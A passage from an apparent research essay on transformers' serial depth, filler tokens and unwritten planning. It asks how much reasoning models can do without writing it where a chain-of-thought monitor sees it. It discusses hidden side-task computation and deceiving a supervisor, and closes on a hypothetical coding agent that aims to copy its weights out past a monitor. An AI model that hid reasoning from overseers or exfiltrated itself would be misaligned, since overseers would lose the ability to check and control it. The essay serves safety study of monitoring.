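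Almost all of this depth comes from adding long lists of numbers. Each layer has three sums over about $d$ numbers, which take about $\log_2 d$ steps each: one to compute the queries, keys and values, one to combine the attention heads, and one to enter the feedforward network. The feedforward network is usually $4d$ wide inside, so its output sum takes $\log_2 d + 2$ steps. Comparing a query with a key takes 7 steps, because these vectors usually contain 128 numbers. The weighted sum over the text takes $\log_2 S$ steps. Everything else takes another 8 steps, which brings the constant to $2 + 7 + 8 = 17$.

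For Gemma 3 1B, the formula gives 1,976, close to the detailed count of 1,954. The close match is partly luck. The formula counts every layer as attending to the whole text, which raises the result, but it leaves out Gemma's additional normalizations, which lowers it.

Take a larger model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens. Since $8{,}192 = 2^{13}$ and $131{,}072 = 2^{17}$, the depth is

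$$60 \times (4 \times 13 + 17 + 17) = 60 \times 86 = 5{,}160.$$

Doubling each quantity in turn has very different effects:

| Change | Depth | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5,160 | |
| text twice as long | 5,220 | 1% |
| vectors twice as wide | 5,400 | 5% |
| twice as many layers | 10,320 | 100% |

Doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of weights in each layer but adds only 240 steps. A 60-layer model would need vectors of more than 17 billion numbers each to fit as many steps as the 120-layer model.

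A wider network can do far more work in parallel without writing anything down, but serial depth barely reflects this. Sheffield and colleagues therefore suggest also tracking the total computation that AI systems can do together between readable tokens. That total would rise sharply if many agents began to exchange activations instead of text.

### Slow growth so far

Sheffield and colleagues find that the depth of open-weight models grows roughly in proportion to $N^{0.26}$, where $N$ is the number of weights a model uses for each token. A model that uses 16 times as many weights per token therefore tends to be only about twice as deep.

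The estimate of future growth assumes that developers keep increasing $N$ in proportion to the square root of training compute, as a 2022 study of efficient training recommends. Depth then grows with the eighth root of compute. If compute keeps growing fivefold per year, depth grows by a factor of $5^{1/8} \approx 1.22$ per year and doubles every three to four years. This is an extrapolation, and a developer who wanted a deeper model could build one sooner. In recent years, however, the depth of open models has hardly increased. Developers have mostly lengthened serial computation by having models write longer traces.

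None of the open models that reason in ordinary text has a depth above 17,000 by this measure. Sheffield and colleagues would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that, but companies don't publish the designs needed to check.

After reports that OpenAI's Astra model uses a recurrent design, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the computation graphs of its frontier models, including Astra, have a depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's. OpenAI has not said how deep GPT-4 is, so this comparison does not give Astra's actual depth. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* treats Pachocki's statement as an answer to the worst fears about the design. But Sheffield and colleagues also think that the models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could have two or three times their depth.

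### How much of the depth do models use?

All these numbers are upper bounds. If the count is right, a cleverer circuit can only lower them, so they can safely be used to show that a model cannot do a certain amount of serial work without writing it down. They are less suitable for comparing models, since one model's bound may be lower only because someone worked harder to reduce it. Sheffield and colleagues recommend that a company with a secret design report its model's depth as a multiple of a public model's, and put equal effort into both calculations.

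A single step of reasoning can also take many of these 5,160 steps. Each layer in that example takes 86 steps, so a model that follows one pointer per layer follows only 60 pointers in a forward pass. In the hand count for Gemma 3 1B, 40% of the steps in a typical layer go to normalization, which only rescales vectors. The feedforward network does far more arithmetic than normalization but adds fewer than half as many steps.

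Models may not use all their layers for successive steps of reasoning. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped single layers of Llama 3.1 70B and measured how much the computations in later layers changed. These changed a lot when the skipped layer was in the first half of the model, and much less when it was in the second half. Skipping a layer in the second half still affected the current prediction, but had almost no effect on the processing of later tokens. The second half seemed mostly to refine the probabilities for the next token.

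Csordás and colleagues also found no sign that harder math problems or questions with more lookups relied more on late layers. They should have if the model combined intermediate results layer by layer. When the researchers compared a shallow Qwen model with a deeper one, layers at the same relative height matched best. The deeper model seemed to spread the same kind of computation over more layers.

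Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended this work to Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. They looked for the point where layers switch from mostly erasing information in the running vector to strengthening what is already there. In nearly every case, this point came 55 to 75% of the way through the layers, regardless of model size or problem difficulty. Training on long written reasoning did not move it, which suggests that such training helps by making the written reasoning longer rather than by deepening the computation in each pass.

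These percentages depend heavily on how effective depth is defined. In the 64-layer model, this transition came at about layer 45, but the model's top five candidates for the next token didn't begin to match its final ones until about layer 60. Another of Hu and colleagues' measures put the effective depth of one 28-layer model at a single layer on grade-school math. They acknowledge that some of their measures are unstable.

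A more controlled experiment partly contradicts both studies. In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) gave models short family stories, such as one in which Michael has a son John and John has a sister Elizabeth. The model had to give Elizabeth's relation to Michael in one word. The stories contained chains of two to ten family links. The researchers found each layer's best guess by applying the model's output step directly to that layer's result.

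In several of the larger models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, plausible answers to short chains appeared several layers earlier than answers to long ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference. The evidence became clearer when Curth and colleagues trained small models on the task, and it was strongest when they made no attempt to preserve the models' general language ability during training.

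The earlier studies averaged over all the tokens of longer answers, which could hide an effect at the one token where the model has to do the work. All three studies also used models far behind today's best. Still, they suggest that models leave part of their depth unused on many problems and that training can get them to use more of it. The small add-on that let Qwen3-8B follow 50 pointers in one pass is further evidence of this.

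### Garbled words and invented tokens

Which tokens we count as interpretable can change the result far more than any improvement in how we count steps. If Gemma 3 1B writes 10,000 tokens and we count them all as interpretable, its opaque serial depth is at most 4,490. If we count none of them as interpretable, the bound is about 45 million, or 10,000 times as large.

Sheffield and colleagues decide this question by the tokens' history, which can give odd results. Suppose one developer adds a set of invented tokens for a model to reason in, and another trains a model so heavily that its ordinary words turn into a private code. People can't follow either trace, but by their rule only the first model's depth increases.

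This was deliberate, because nobody can tell before training whether a trace will stay readable. Sheffield and colleagues considered requiring readable English, but worried that companies might then train their models to write clean-looking traces that no longer reflect their reasoning. They also considered treating any output of only a few bits as interpretable. That rule would be simple to apply, but it would accept the invented tokens.

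Brown-Cohen and colleagues rely more on judgement and on tests of the trained model. They also point out that a readable token is only a snapshot of a computation and may not reveal how the model arrived at it.

A low depth by either definition supports the necessity claim, since it limits how much serial work can happen between written tokens. A low depth by the Redwood definition is no evidence for the visibility claim, because a model can have a low depth and still write an unreadable trace.

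### DeepSeek's 16 numbers

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model with 61 layers, has a high depth because of what Sheffield and colleagues call a flaw in their definition. The model carries several running vectors through the network in parallel instead of one. According to *The Birkhoff Geometry of Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026), the design uses four vectors and mixes them with a four-by-four table of weights. Each row and column of the table must add up to one, so that repeated mixing doesn't make the signal grow.

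To produce such a table, the model divides each row by its sum. This upsets the columns, so it then divides each column by its sum, which upsets the rows again, though less. After 20 rounds, both are nearly right. Each round has to wait for the one before, so the procedure adds about 100 steps to the longest path. It runs twice per layer, for a total of

$$100 \times 2 \times 61 = 12{,}200 \text{ steps}.$$

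The procedure takes in only 16 numbers and has no learned weights, so it has little room for a hidden plan. It also seems unnecessary. In *mHC-lite*, Yang and Gao (2026) build the table directly as a weighted average of permutation matrices, each of which only reorders the streams. Four streams have just 24 possible orders, so this takes very few sequential steps. Their models performed at least as well as models that used the 20 rounds.

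Sheffield and colleagues report that leaving the procedure out shortens DeepSeek's longest path by 25%, so on their figures the flaw inflates the depth by about a third. The depth falls by less than the full 12,200 because another path through the network is nearly as long.

Larger gates would mostly solve the problem. The 16 numbers total 512 bits, so a gate with two 256-bit inputs could do all 20 rounds in one step. But such a gate could also compute small learned parts of a network in one step, and those parts should count toward the depth. To prevent this, Sheffield and colleagues would have to treat the weights as inputs instead of constants. Even then, a similar procedure on a larger table would still cause the problem. They suggest that a better measure might weight each path by how much computation it contains.

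For now, they recommend explaining such cases individually. An error of a third is also small compared with the changes the measure is mainly meant to detect. For example, a model that passed its hidden state from token to token for 1,000 tokens would have about 1,000 times the depth of a single forward pass.

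## Can extra tokens help without spelling out the reasoning?

Suppose a prompt contains a question, a row of 100 dots, and then a request for an immediate answer. The dots contain no information about the question, and the model can't write down any steps. Many current models still answer more accurately with the dots than without them. Researchers call such tokens filler, padding or pause tokens, and they also use counting numbers, the alphabet or lists of animals in place of dots.

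Each dot gives the model one more position to compute in, with its own vector at every layer. All 100 positions can use information from the question, because it comes before them, and the model processes them in parallel. The dots are identical, but their positions differ, so the model can do a different part of the computation at each one. The position that produces the answer then uses their results.

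However, filler tokens don't add layers, and they don't carry results back to the first layer, because the next token is another dot whatever the model has computed. Filler therefore makes the computation wider but not deeper, apart from slightly longer sums in attention. The post *Filler tokens don’t allow sequential reasoning* compares filler to enlarging a network's layers, and a chain of thought to adding more layers.

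If the number of dots is fixed, it doesn't matter whether the user or the model writes them. But a model that could choose to write anywhere from 1 to 1,024 dots could pass on up to ten bits through that choice. The dots would then carry a result, as in the construction by Jiang and colleagues that stores its input in the length of a meaningless text.

### Adding triples and chaining hashes

Suppose a model has to find out whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. To keep the example small, take four two-digit numbers and add each digit separately, dropping any carry, so that 7 + 3 gives 0. The list is A = 01, B = 10, C = 73 and D = 27. The model can use one dot for each pair:

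| Dot | Pair | Sum | Third number needed | In the list? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A + B | 11 | 99 | no |
| 2 | A + C | 74 | 36 | no |
| 3 | A + D | 28 | 82 | no |
| 4 | B + C | 83 | 27 | yes, D |
| 5 | B + D | 37 | 73 | yes, C |
| 6 | C + D | 90 | 10 | yes, B |

First, every dot adds the two numbers in its pair. Next, every dot searches the list for the missing number. The answer position then checks whether any dot has found one. For a list of 1,000 numbers, which has about 166 million triples, these three stages are enough if there are 499,500 dots, one for each pair.

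A chain of 1,000 hashes does not split up like this. Every dot can compute the first hash, but none can start on the second without the first's result, so a million dots get no further than one. Cryptographers have proved that, for an idealized hash function with random outputs, there is almost no chance of completing the chain in fewer rounds of queries than it has hashes, even with many queries in each round.

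The dots could help only by letting the model guess ahead. At each dot, the model could compute the second step from a different possible result of the first, then keep the answer that started from the correct result. As with lookup tables, this is feasible for a hash with ten bits of output but not for one with 256. *Filler tokens don’t allow sequential reasoning* points out that this trick can shorten many computations that look serial, though most of the work is discarded.

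### How far padding goes in theory

A transformer with a fixed number of layers stays within TC0 even with padding, as long as the number of dots grows only polynomially with the input length. This is because Merrill and Sabharwal's constant-depth circuit for a forward pass still has polynomial size when the text includes the dots. So if TC0 and NC1 differ, the transformer still can't solve the five-object problem without written steps.

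With enough padding, transformers can solve every problem in TC0. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* proves this using the fact that every such problem can be written as a logical formula. The formula combines conditions on individual positions with phrases such as "there is a position $i$ such that" or "for most pairs of positions $i$ and $j$". For example, the task with the triples becomes "there are positions $i$, $j$ and $k$ whose numbers add up to zero". For a formula with $m$ variables, the proof uses about $n^m$ padding tokens, one for each way to assign positions to the variables.

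The token for $i = 2$, $j = 5$ and $k = 9$ checks whether the numbers at those three positions add up to zero. It then averages the results of all tokens with the same $i$ and $j$. If the average is above zero, at least one $k$ works for $i = 2$ and $j = 5$. Later layers deal with $j$ and $i in the same way. The number of layers depends only on the formula, but the number of tokens grows quickly, from 1,728 for a list of 12 numbers to a billion for a list of 1,000. The method with one dot per pair needs far fewer tokens.

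*Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) proves that, at constant precision, these transformers can solve more problems with pause tokens than without them. With polynomially many pause tokens, they can solve every problem in AC0. Circuits of some fixed polynomial size can simulate the transformers that have no pause tokens, but some problems in AC0 need larger circuits.

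That proof is for non-uniform families of transformers. For uniform ones, London and Kanade prove a gap only when the number of layers is fixed and there are more than polynomially many pause tokens. With logarithmic precision, transformers with padding can solve every problem in TC0, but London and Kanade could not prove that transformers without padding can't. They also show that, with constant precision, padding does not replace layers. For any number of layers, some deeper transformer can solve problems that transformers with that many layers can't, even if both have polynomially many pause tokens.

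Results about padding depend less on idealized assumptions than most results about transformers do. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill et al., 2026) shows that padded transformers can solve the same classes of problems with soft or hard attention and with narrow or wide vectors, as long as each position has enough bits to record its index. Only precision and the number of layers change these classes.

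### Early experiments with dots

In 2023, researchers who tested filler tokens on Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 found no benefit. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, therefore tested whether a transformer could learn to use them at all. They trained a model with four layers and 34 million weights from scratch on the triples task, with three digits per number. On lists of 6 numbers, the model could learn the task with or without filler dots. On lists of 12, it reached 100% accuracy with dots. Without them it reached 66%, which was close to guessing, even after training for five times as many steps.

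In a second task, the model had to count pairs that add up to zero after a rule had shifted every digit. The rule came at the end of the list, so the model couldn't start counting pairs until it had read the whole list. The best model reached 93.6% with filler, 78.7% without it and 95.1% with written steps.

Models learned to use the dots only with particular training data. On the triples task, half of the examples contained dots and the other half contained the pair sums, written out in a fixed order. These written sums gave the model examples of a computation that can be split across positions. When Pfau and colleagues trained models on dots alone, with lists of 14 numbers, accuracy stayed at about 71%, no better than without filler. When they used written solutions in which later steps depended on earlier results, the models did not learn to use the dots in eight of nine runs.

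London and Kanade had similar trouble with parity. Their two-layer model learned to use pause tokens only when the training data specified which partial result to compute at each one. It then handled strings of about 100 bits or more, where the same model without pause tokens was only guessing. They attributed part of the gain to the causal mask, which lets every pause token attend to all the bits but, within the original string, lets only the last position do so. Since training data for reasoning mostly consists of sequential steps, they thought models were unlikely to learn to use such tokens for deceptive reasoning.

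### Larger models use filler without special training

Later models benefited from filler without any examples of how to split up the work. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on 907 fairly easy competition math problems and made it answer at once. Its accuracy rose from 45% to 51% when the numbers from 1 to 300 followed each problem. Dots, dummy Latin text and five copies of the problem worked about equally well. Telling the model that the numbers were distractors made no difference. The first model with a measurable gain was Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, while GPT-4 gained nothing. Very long filler often lowered accuracy again.

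The post *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, from September 2026, reports similar tests on OpenAI's Astra. The columns show how far the filler counted and by how many percentage points accuracy changed:

| Test | Without filler | To 10 | To 100 | To 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| competition mathematics | 77.1% | +2.1 | +9.5 | +12.4 |
| graduate-level science questions | 89.4% | 0 | +3.7 | +3.7 |
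| hash | 20.4% | +1.1 | +3.9 | +3.7 |
| chains of lookups | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| strategic scheming, numeric answers | 92.5% | −14.2 | −10.4 | −3.8 |

Counting to 500 eliminated about half of Astra's errors in competition mathematics. Scores did not change on tests that Astra already solved almost perfectly. On the hash test, which the post lists among the tasks that need serial reasoning, filler eliminated only about 5% of the errors. We would expect this if filler adds no serial depth, but the tests differ in too many other ways for it to be strong evidence.

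The drop on the scheming test is harder to explain, and the post offers no explanation. The test has only 106 questions, so the size of the drop is uncertain. With filler up to 500, the remaining loss could be due to chance.

Filler has mixed effects on other models too. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 of them using the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler. On four-digit multiplication, Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 71.8% to 81.8%, while GLM-5 fell from 42.2% to 39.2%. With lists of words as filler, another model, Qwen3.5-397B, stopped giving short answers and its accuracy fell to almost zero.

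Some gains from filler tokens don't come from extra computation. In one multiplication test, Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler positions from attending to anything before them, including the question. Qwen3-235B still did better with filler than without it, although it could not have worked on the question at those positions. The researchers suggest the filler may have changed how the model distributes its attention.

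Outsiders can't run this check on Astra, because OpenAI has not released its weights. Astra also may not be a standard transformer. The news site Forkast reports that it uses recurrent depth, which usually means applying the same layers several times. If Astra also passed hidden vectors from each position to the next, a row of dots would add serial depth too, but Pachocki's comparison of Astra's depth with GPT-4's makes it unlikely that Astra passes vectors this way.

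### Intermediate results above the dots

Researchers can look at what happens at the filler positions in open models. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) studied DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. One of its tasks gives equations such as $ab = 51$ and $da = 2ab - 21$ and asks for $3da - 79$, where $ab$ and $da$ are each a single variable. Starting from 51, the model has to compute 102, 81, 243 and then 164. Filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy on this task from 31% to 61%.

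Brauer and colleagues, like Curth and colleagues, applied the model's output step to the activations at every layer, but they also included every filler position. Without filler, the values appeared at the answer position, with those from later steps in higher layers. With 25 dots, the values were spread across the dots but kept the same order from lower to higher layers. When the model wrote out its steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. This fits the idea that filler adds width but not depth, though they made the comparison on only one task and by eye.

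They also tested whether the model used what it computed at the dots. For questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", they replaced the activations at 100 dots with those from a question about a different fact. The other question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. Filler placed before the question did not help, as expected from the causal mask.

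Filler tokens can nearly double accuracy on a chain of dependent steps, even though they don't add layers. A reply to *Filler tokens don’t allow sequential reasoning* offers an explanation. A model may be unable to do a difficult step, such as a multiplication, within three layers unless it can spread the work over many positions. Finishing the step in fewer layers leaves more for the steps that follow.

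### What can stay unwritten

Like filler tokens, text about an unrelated subject can give a model extra computation for solving a problem. In *preliminary explorations on latent side task uplift*, Claude Opus 4.5 received an arithmetic problem and wrote irrelevant text before answering it. After one line of text, it solved about half of the problems with five operations. After 240 lines, it solved about half of the problems with six, which is a small gain.

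This limits what we can infer from the necessity claim. A task can be hard because it takes a lot of work or because it takes many steps in a row, and only the second forces a model to write down intermediate results. A model that has learned to split a large search into parallel parts could carry it out while writing unrelated text, such as a weather report. Baherwani and colleagues also found that filler helped Opus 4.5 follow a simple hidden rule while it worked on its main task.

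Someone with access to the activations may still be able to detect such work. Brauer and colleagues had a second language model interpret the tokens that the activations most resembled. The second model recovered the intermediate values in 82 to 94% of the cases the original model answered correctly. But these values were single numbers or names, and the original models had not been trained to hide them.

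So far, filler is a weak substitute for written reasoning. On Greenblatt's competition problems, Opus 4.5 reached 51% with filler and 90.6% when it could write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning. Training models to use filler could narrow this gap, but the first attempts produced no lasting benefit. Baherwani and colleagues tried both reinforcement learning and training on examples with Qwen3-235B.

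Better training would not change the limit on serial depth. Sheffield and colleagues' formula gives a model with 60 layers and vectors of 8,192 numbers a serial depth of 4,560 for a question of 100 tokens. Adding 1,000 dots gives the model eleven times as many positions but raises the depth only to 4,800. If the model instead writes 1,000 tokens that each depend on the one before, the chain of serial steps can be about 1,000 times as long. Reasoning that needs such a long chain still has to pass through the written tokens.

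## Does strategic planning need a long chain of steps?

Liu, Preechakul and colleagues use Sudoku to illustrate the difference between how much work a problem takes and how many steps must be done in order. Fifty easy puzzles may take as much work as one very hard one, but fifty people can solve the easy ones at the same time. In the hard puzzle, each number depends on others, so extra people hardly help.

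Planning can be difficult in both ways. An agent with ten options at each of six stages has a million possible plans, far too many for a person to compare. A wide enough network could in principle evaluate them all at once, and it would need only enough depth to follow a single plan through its six stages. Adding a seventh stage multiplies the number of plans by ten but lengthens the chain by only one stage. The necessity claim therefore depends on how far ahead an agent has to forecast, and whether the forecast can be computed in fewer steps.

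### A machine that wears out

The best formal support for the planning premise comes from the study of Markov decision processes. Such a process has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each outcome of each action, and a reward for each action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy specifies which action to take in each state, and the planning problem is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward.

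Suppose a machine is either good or worn, and each week its owner can run it or repair it:

| State | Action | Earnings | State next week |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | run | 10 | good or worn, with equal probability |
| worn | run | 4 | worn |
| worn | repair | −4 | good |

The owner will scrap the machine after a fixed number of weeks. To find the best policy, we can work backward from the end. Let $G_k$ and $W_k$ be the most that the owner can expect to earn with $k$ weeks left, starting from a good or a worn machine. Then

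$$G_k = 10 + \tfrac12 G_{k-1} + \tfrac12 W_{k-1}, \qquad W_k = \max\{\,4 + W_{k-1},\ -4 + G_{k-1}\}.$$

| Weeks left | $G_k$ | $W_k$ | Best action if worn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | run |
| 2 | 17 | 8 | run |
| 3 | 22.5 | 13 | repair |
| 4 | 27.75 | 18.5 | repair |

Each row depends on the one above it, so this method takes 1,000 steps in a row for 1,000 weeks.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that planning in these processes is P-complete, whether the agent plans for a fixed number of steps, plans forever but gives later rewards less weight, or maximizes its long-run average reward. Planning is therefore unlikely to have an efficient parallel algorithm, as *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* explains.

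### Why chance makes planning serial

Evaluating a circuit is P-complete even if it has only AND and OR gates. We can see where the difficulty comes from by turning such a circuit into a decision process. Each gate is a state, and the agent starts at the output gate and moves backward toward the inputs. At an OR gate, it chooses which of the two incoming wires to follow. At an AND gate, it is sent down one at random. The agent earns a reward of 1 if it ends at an input whose value is 1.

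The agent can be certain of the reward exactly when the circuit outputs 1. The agent chooses which input wire to follow at an OR gate, so one wire carrying a 1 is enough, but chance chooses at an AND gate, so both wires must carry a 1. Computing the value of the best policy is therefore enough to evaluate the circuit.

Without chance, nothing plays the part of the AND gates. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed that if every action has a single certain outcome, all three versions of the problem can be solved very fast in parallel. For a fixed number of steps, the method is the same doubling that works for permutations. Let $B_k(s,t)$ be the highest total reward for getting from state $s$ to state $t$ in $k$ steps. Then

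$$B_{2k}(s,t) = \max_m \,\bigl[B_k(s,m) + B_k(m,t)\bigr],$$

where $m$ is the state halfway. About ten rounds are enough for a plan of 1,000 steps.

When outcomes depend on chance, we can't work out the first half of a plan separately in this way. Suppose one action leads to an excellent or a terrible position with equal probability, and another always leads to a mediocre one. Which action is better depends on how good each position is, and we don't know that until we have solved the second half.

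The parallel method for outcomes that are certain also assumes that someone can list all the states. An agent's situation is usually described by features, such as which accounts it can use and which files it has changed. Thirty yes-or-no features give about a billion states. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* cites a proof by Bylander that deterministic planning is PSPACE-complete when the description is this compact. PSPACE contains every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and most theorists think it is much larger than P. Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues (1997) found in *Encyclopaedia of Complexity Results for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems* that planning problems range from highly parallelizable to requiring exponential space, depending on the kind of policy and on how the process is described.

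As with the permanent, the hardest of these problems do little to support the claim that a model must write down its hard reasoning, because even polynomially many written tokens are probably not enough to solve them. Even an agent that writes out its reasoning therefore has to settle for a good enough plan, which may take far fewer steps to find.

### What the worst case leaves open

Brown-Cohen and colleagues infer from the 1987 result that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in one forward pass. But that result is about the hardest cases, and many planning problems may be much easier.

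The worn machine is an easy case, because the best policy is to repair it unless fewer than three weeks remain. An owner with 1,000 weeks left can apply this rule without working through a chain of 1,000 steps. *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* and the 1987 paper deal with exact solutions, but near-optimal ones can take much less computation. *Solving H-horizon, stationary Markov decision problems in time proportional to log(H)* shows that the time needed to come within a chosen margin of the best policy grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Planning for a million weeks then takes about twice as long as planning for a thousand.

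The circuit example also becomes easier if the agent accepts a small risk. Suppose the circuit outputs 0 only because of one bad input behind 20 AND gates in a row. The agent would reach that input about once in a million attempts. Distinguishing this circuit from one that outputs 1 matters for the proof, but it would make little difference to an agent that wanted the reward.

Settling for an approximate answer does not always help, however. In the decision problems that Liu, Preechakul and colleagues constructed, the agent sees two circuits and may select gates from only one of them. If every gate it selects outputs 1, its reward is the depth of the deepest one. One circuit is complicated, and the other is a simple chain of known length. The agent's first choice shows which circuit it judges to contain the deeper gate with output 1. We could estimate the depth of that gate in the complicated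 circuit by offering the agent chains of length 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, all in parallel. Computing even a rough estimate is P-complete, so no fast parallel policy can choose well in all these problems unless every problem in P has a fast parallel algorithm.

These problems are deterministic, but they don't contradict the result on deterministic planning because they have too many states to list. The agent can select exponentially many combinations of gates, and each combination is a different state.

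### Plans that training has stored

A person can follow the repair rule without knowing how it was derived. Similarly, training may do a long computation once and store the result in a network's weights, so that a forward pass only has to look up the right action.

*Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (Feng and Zhong, 2023) shows that choosing the best action can be far easier than predicting its value. It constructs decision processes in which a constant-depth circuit can choose the best action in every state, although computing how much reward that action will bring is P-complete. For example, a worker might evaluate a circuit gate by gate and get paid only if the last gate outputs 1. The best action is always to evaluate the next gate, which takes no foresight, but predicting the pay requires evaluating the whole circuit.

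In another class of processes, choosing the best action is NP-complete even though the rules are simple. Under the usual conjectures, constant-depth networks of polynomial size can't represent the best policy for these processes, so they can't learn it through training.

Hidden information can also make it impractical to work out a plan in advance and store it. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that planning is PSPACE-complete when the agent sees only part of the state, and that there is most likely no efficient way to carry out the best policy in every such process, even after unlimited computation in advance. An agent trying to deceive a supervisor faces this kind of problem, because it can't see what the supervisor knows. But these too are worst-case results about the best policy, and deceiving a particular supervisor may not require the best policy.

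### Chess without search

Chess was an early test of how much planning a network can do in one pass. Conventional chess programs search through many sequences of moves before each turn. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained transformers to imitate the judgments of Stockfish 16, a leading program of this kind. Stockfish estimated the chance of winning after every legal move in positions from 10 million human games. This produced 15 billion training examples and would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 8,900 days. To choose a move, their largest model, with 16 layers, estimates the value of each legal move in one pass and picks the highest. The passes for different moves don't depend on each other, so they can run in parallel without lengthening the chain of serial steps.

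This model reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, getting the whole sequence of moves right. Only 1.3% of the starting positions had appeared in training, so it wasn't simply remembering them. Against other programs its rating was only 2299, while the version of Stockfish it had learned from reached 2713.

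Search still improves play even with a strong network. Ruoss and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that combines a network with search, in a tournament with their own models. It was rated 2418 when it used only the network's estimates of positions, and 2858 with 400 rounds of search per move. By the usual formula, a rating gap of 440 means the stronger player should score about 93% of the points.

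Among small models with the same number of weights, the share of puzzles solved rose from 79.5% with 8 layers to 81.3% with 16, then fell back to 79.5% with 32. Training apparently did not make the models use the additional layers for a longer search.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) investigates whether the network that suggests moves in the chess engine Leela looks ahead or relies on rules of thumb. The network is a 15-layer transformer that treats each square of the board as a token. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, it should already be using h4 when it chooses the knight move.

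To find out, they replaced the activations at a single square and layer with those from a slightly altered position. Doing this in the tenth layer at the square of White's second move, such as h4 here, lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the square of the first move, the most important other square had a much smaller effect, equivalent to a drop from 50% to about 37%. An attention head in the twelfth layer often carried information from the square of White's second move back to the square of the first. A probe, a small model trained to read the activations, predicted White's second move with 92% accuracy.

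Jenner and colleagues selected puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not, so their result shows that the network can look ahead, but not that it always does. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play, but that this varies greatly between positions. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles on which learned preferences override the look-ahead. The network can also find plans with more distant goals. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), a related network found a famous king walk played by the grandmaster Nigel Short.

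Planning seven moves in one pass through 15 layers is impressive. But these networks learned only chess, which has fixed rules, from an enormous number of examples, so we can't infer from their results how far a language model can plan without writing anything.

### Choosing the rhyme first

To complete a rhyming couplet, a language model has to end the second line on a word that rhymes with the end of the first. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes two ways to do this. The model can improvise, looking for a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line, or it can plan, choosing the rhyme first and writing the rest of the line to lead up to it.

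In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku planned the ending of a line of verse before writing it. They had guessed that it wrote word by word without much forethought. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings before it began the next line, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When the researchers changed these representations, both the last word and the words leading up to it changed.

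*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) counts a model as planning without writing its plan down only if a representation of a future word causes the model to write both that word and a context in which it fits. Being able to read the future word from the activations isn't enough, because a probe could also predict the future output of a model that always writes the same token.

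One study tested open Qwen-3 models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". To correctly write "an" rather than "a", a model has to anticipate the noun that follows. The model with 14 billion weights wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, while the two smallest always wrote "a". Suppressing the representations of words like "accountant" made the correct "an" less likely. On couplets, the models often identified a rhyme ahead of time, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

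In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested models from three families, with up to 70 billion weights, and found a similar gap between having information and using it. In the largest model of each family, a probe could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. When Ma and Rui replaced these activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme, up to 63% of Gemma-3-27B's completions switched to the other rhyme. The replacement had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, because these models continued to rely on the last word of the first line.

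In Gemma, the line break takes over this role at about layer 30, so later tokens can read the choice of rhyme in the layers above. The limit on serial depth doesn't prevent this, because the information only moves up through the layers and across to later tokens. A model can therefore keep to a plan for many tokens without writing it down, but it can't extend the plan by more steps than there are layers left unless it writes something.

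Choosing a rhyme and then a few words to lead up to it also takes very few steps. These experiments show that models can plan without writing the plan down, but not that they can do so when the planning takes many steps.

### Does deception take long deliberation?

Hanna and Ameisen warn that unwritten planning could let a model scheme without alerting a monitor. A hypothetical coding agent at a software company helps show how far a model's limited depth would prevent this. The agent has developed the goal of copying its own weights to an outside server. The weights are too large to send all at once, and a monitor reads the agent's trace.

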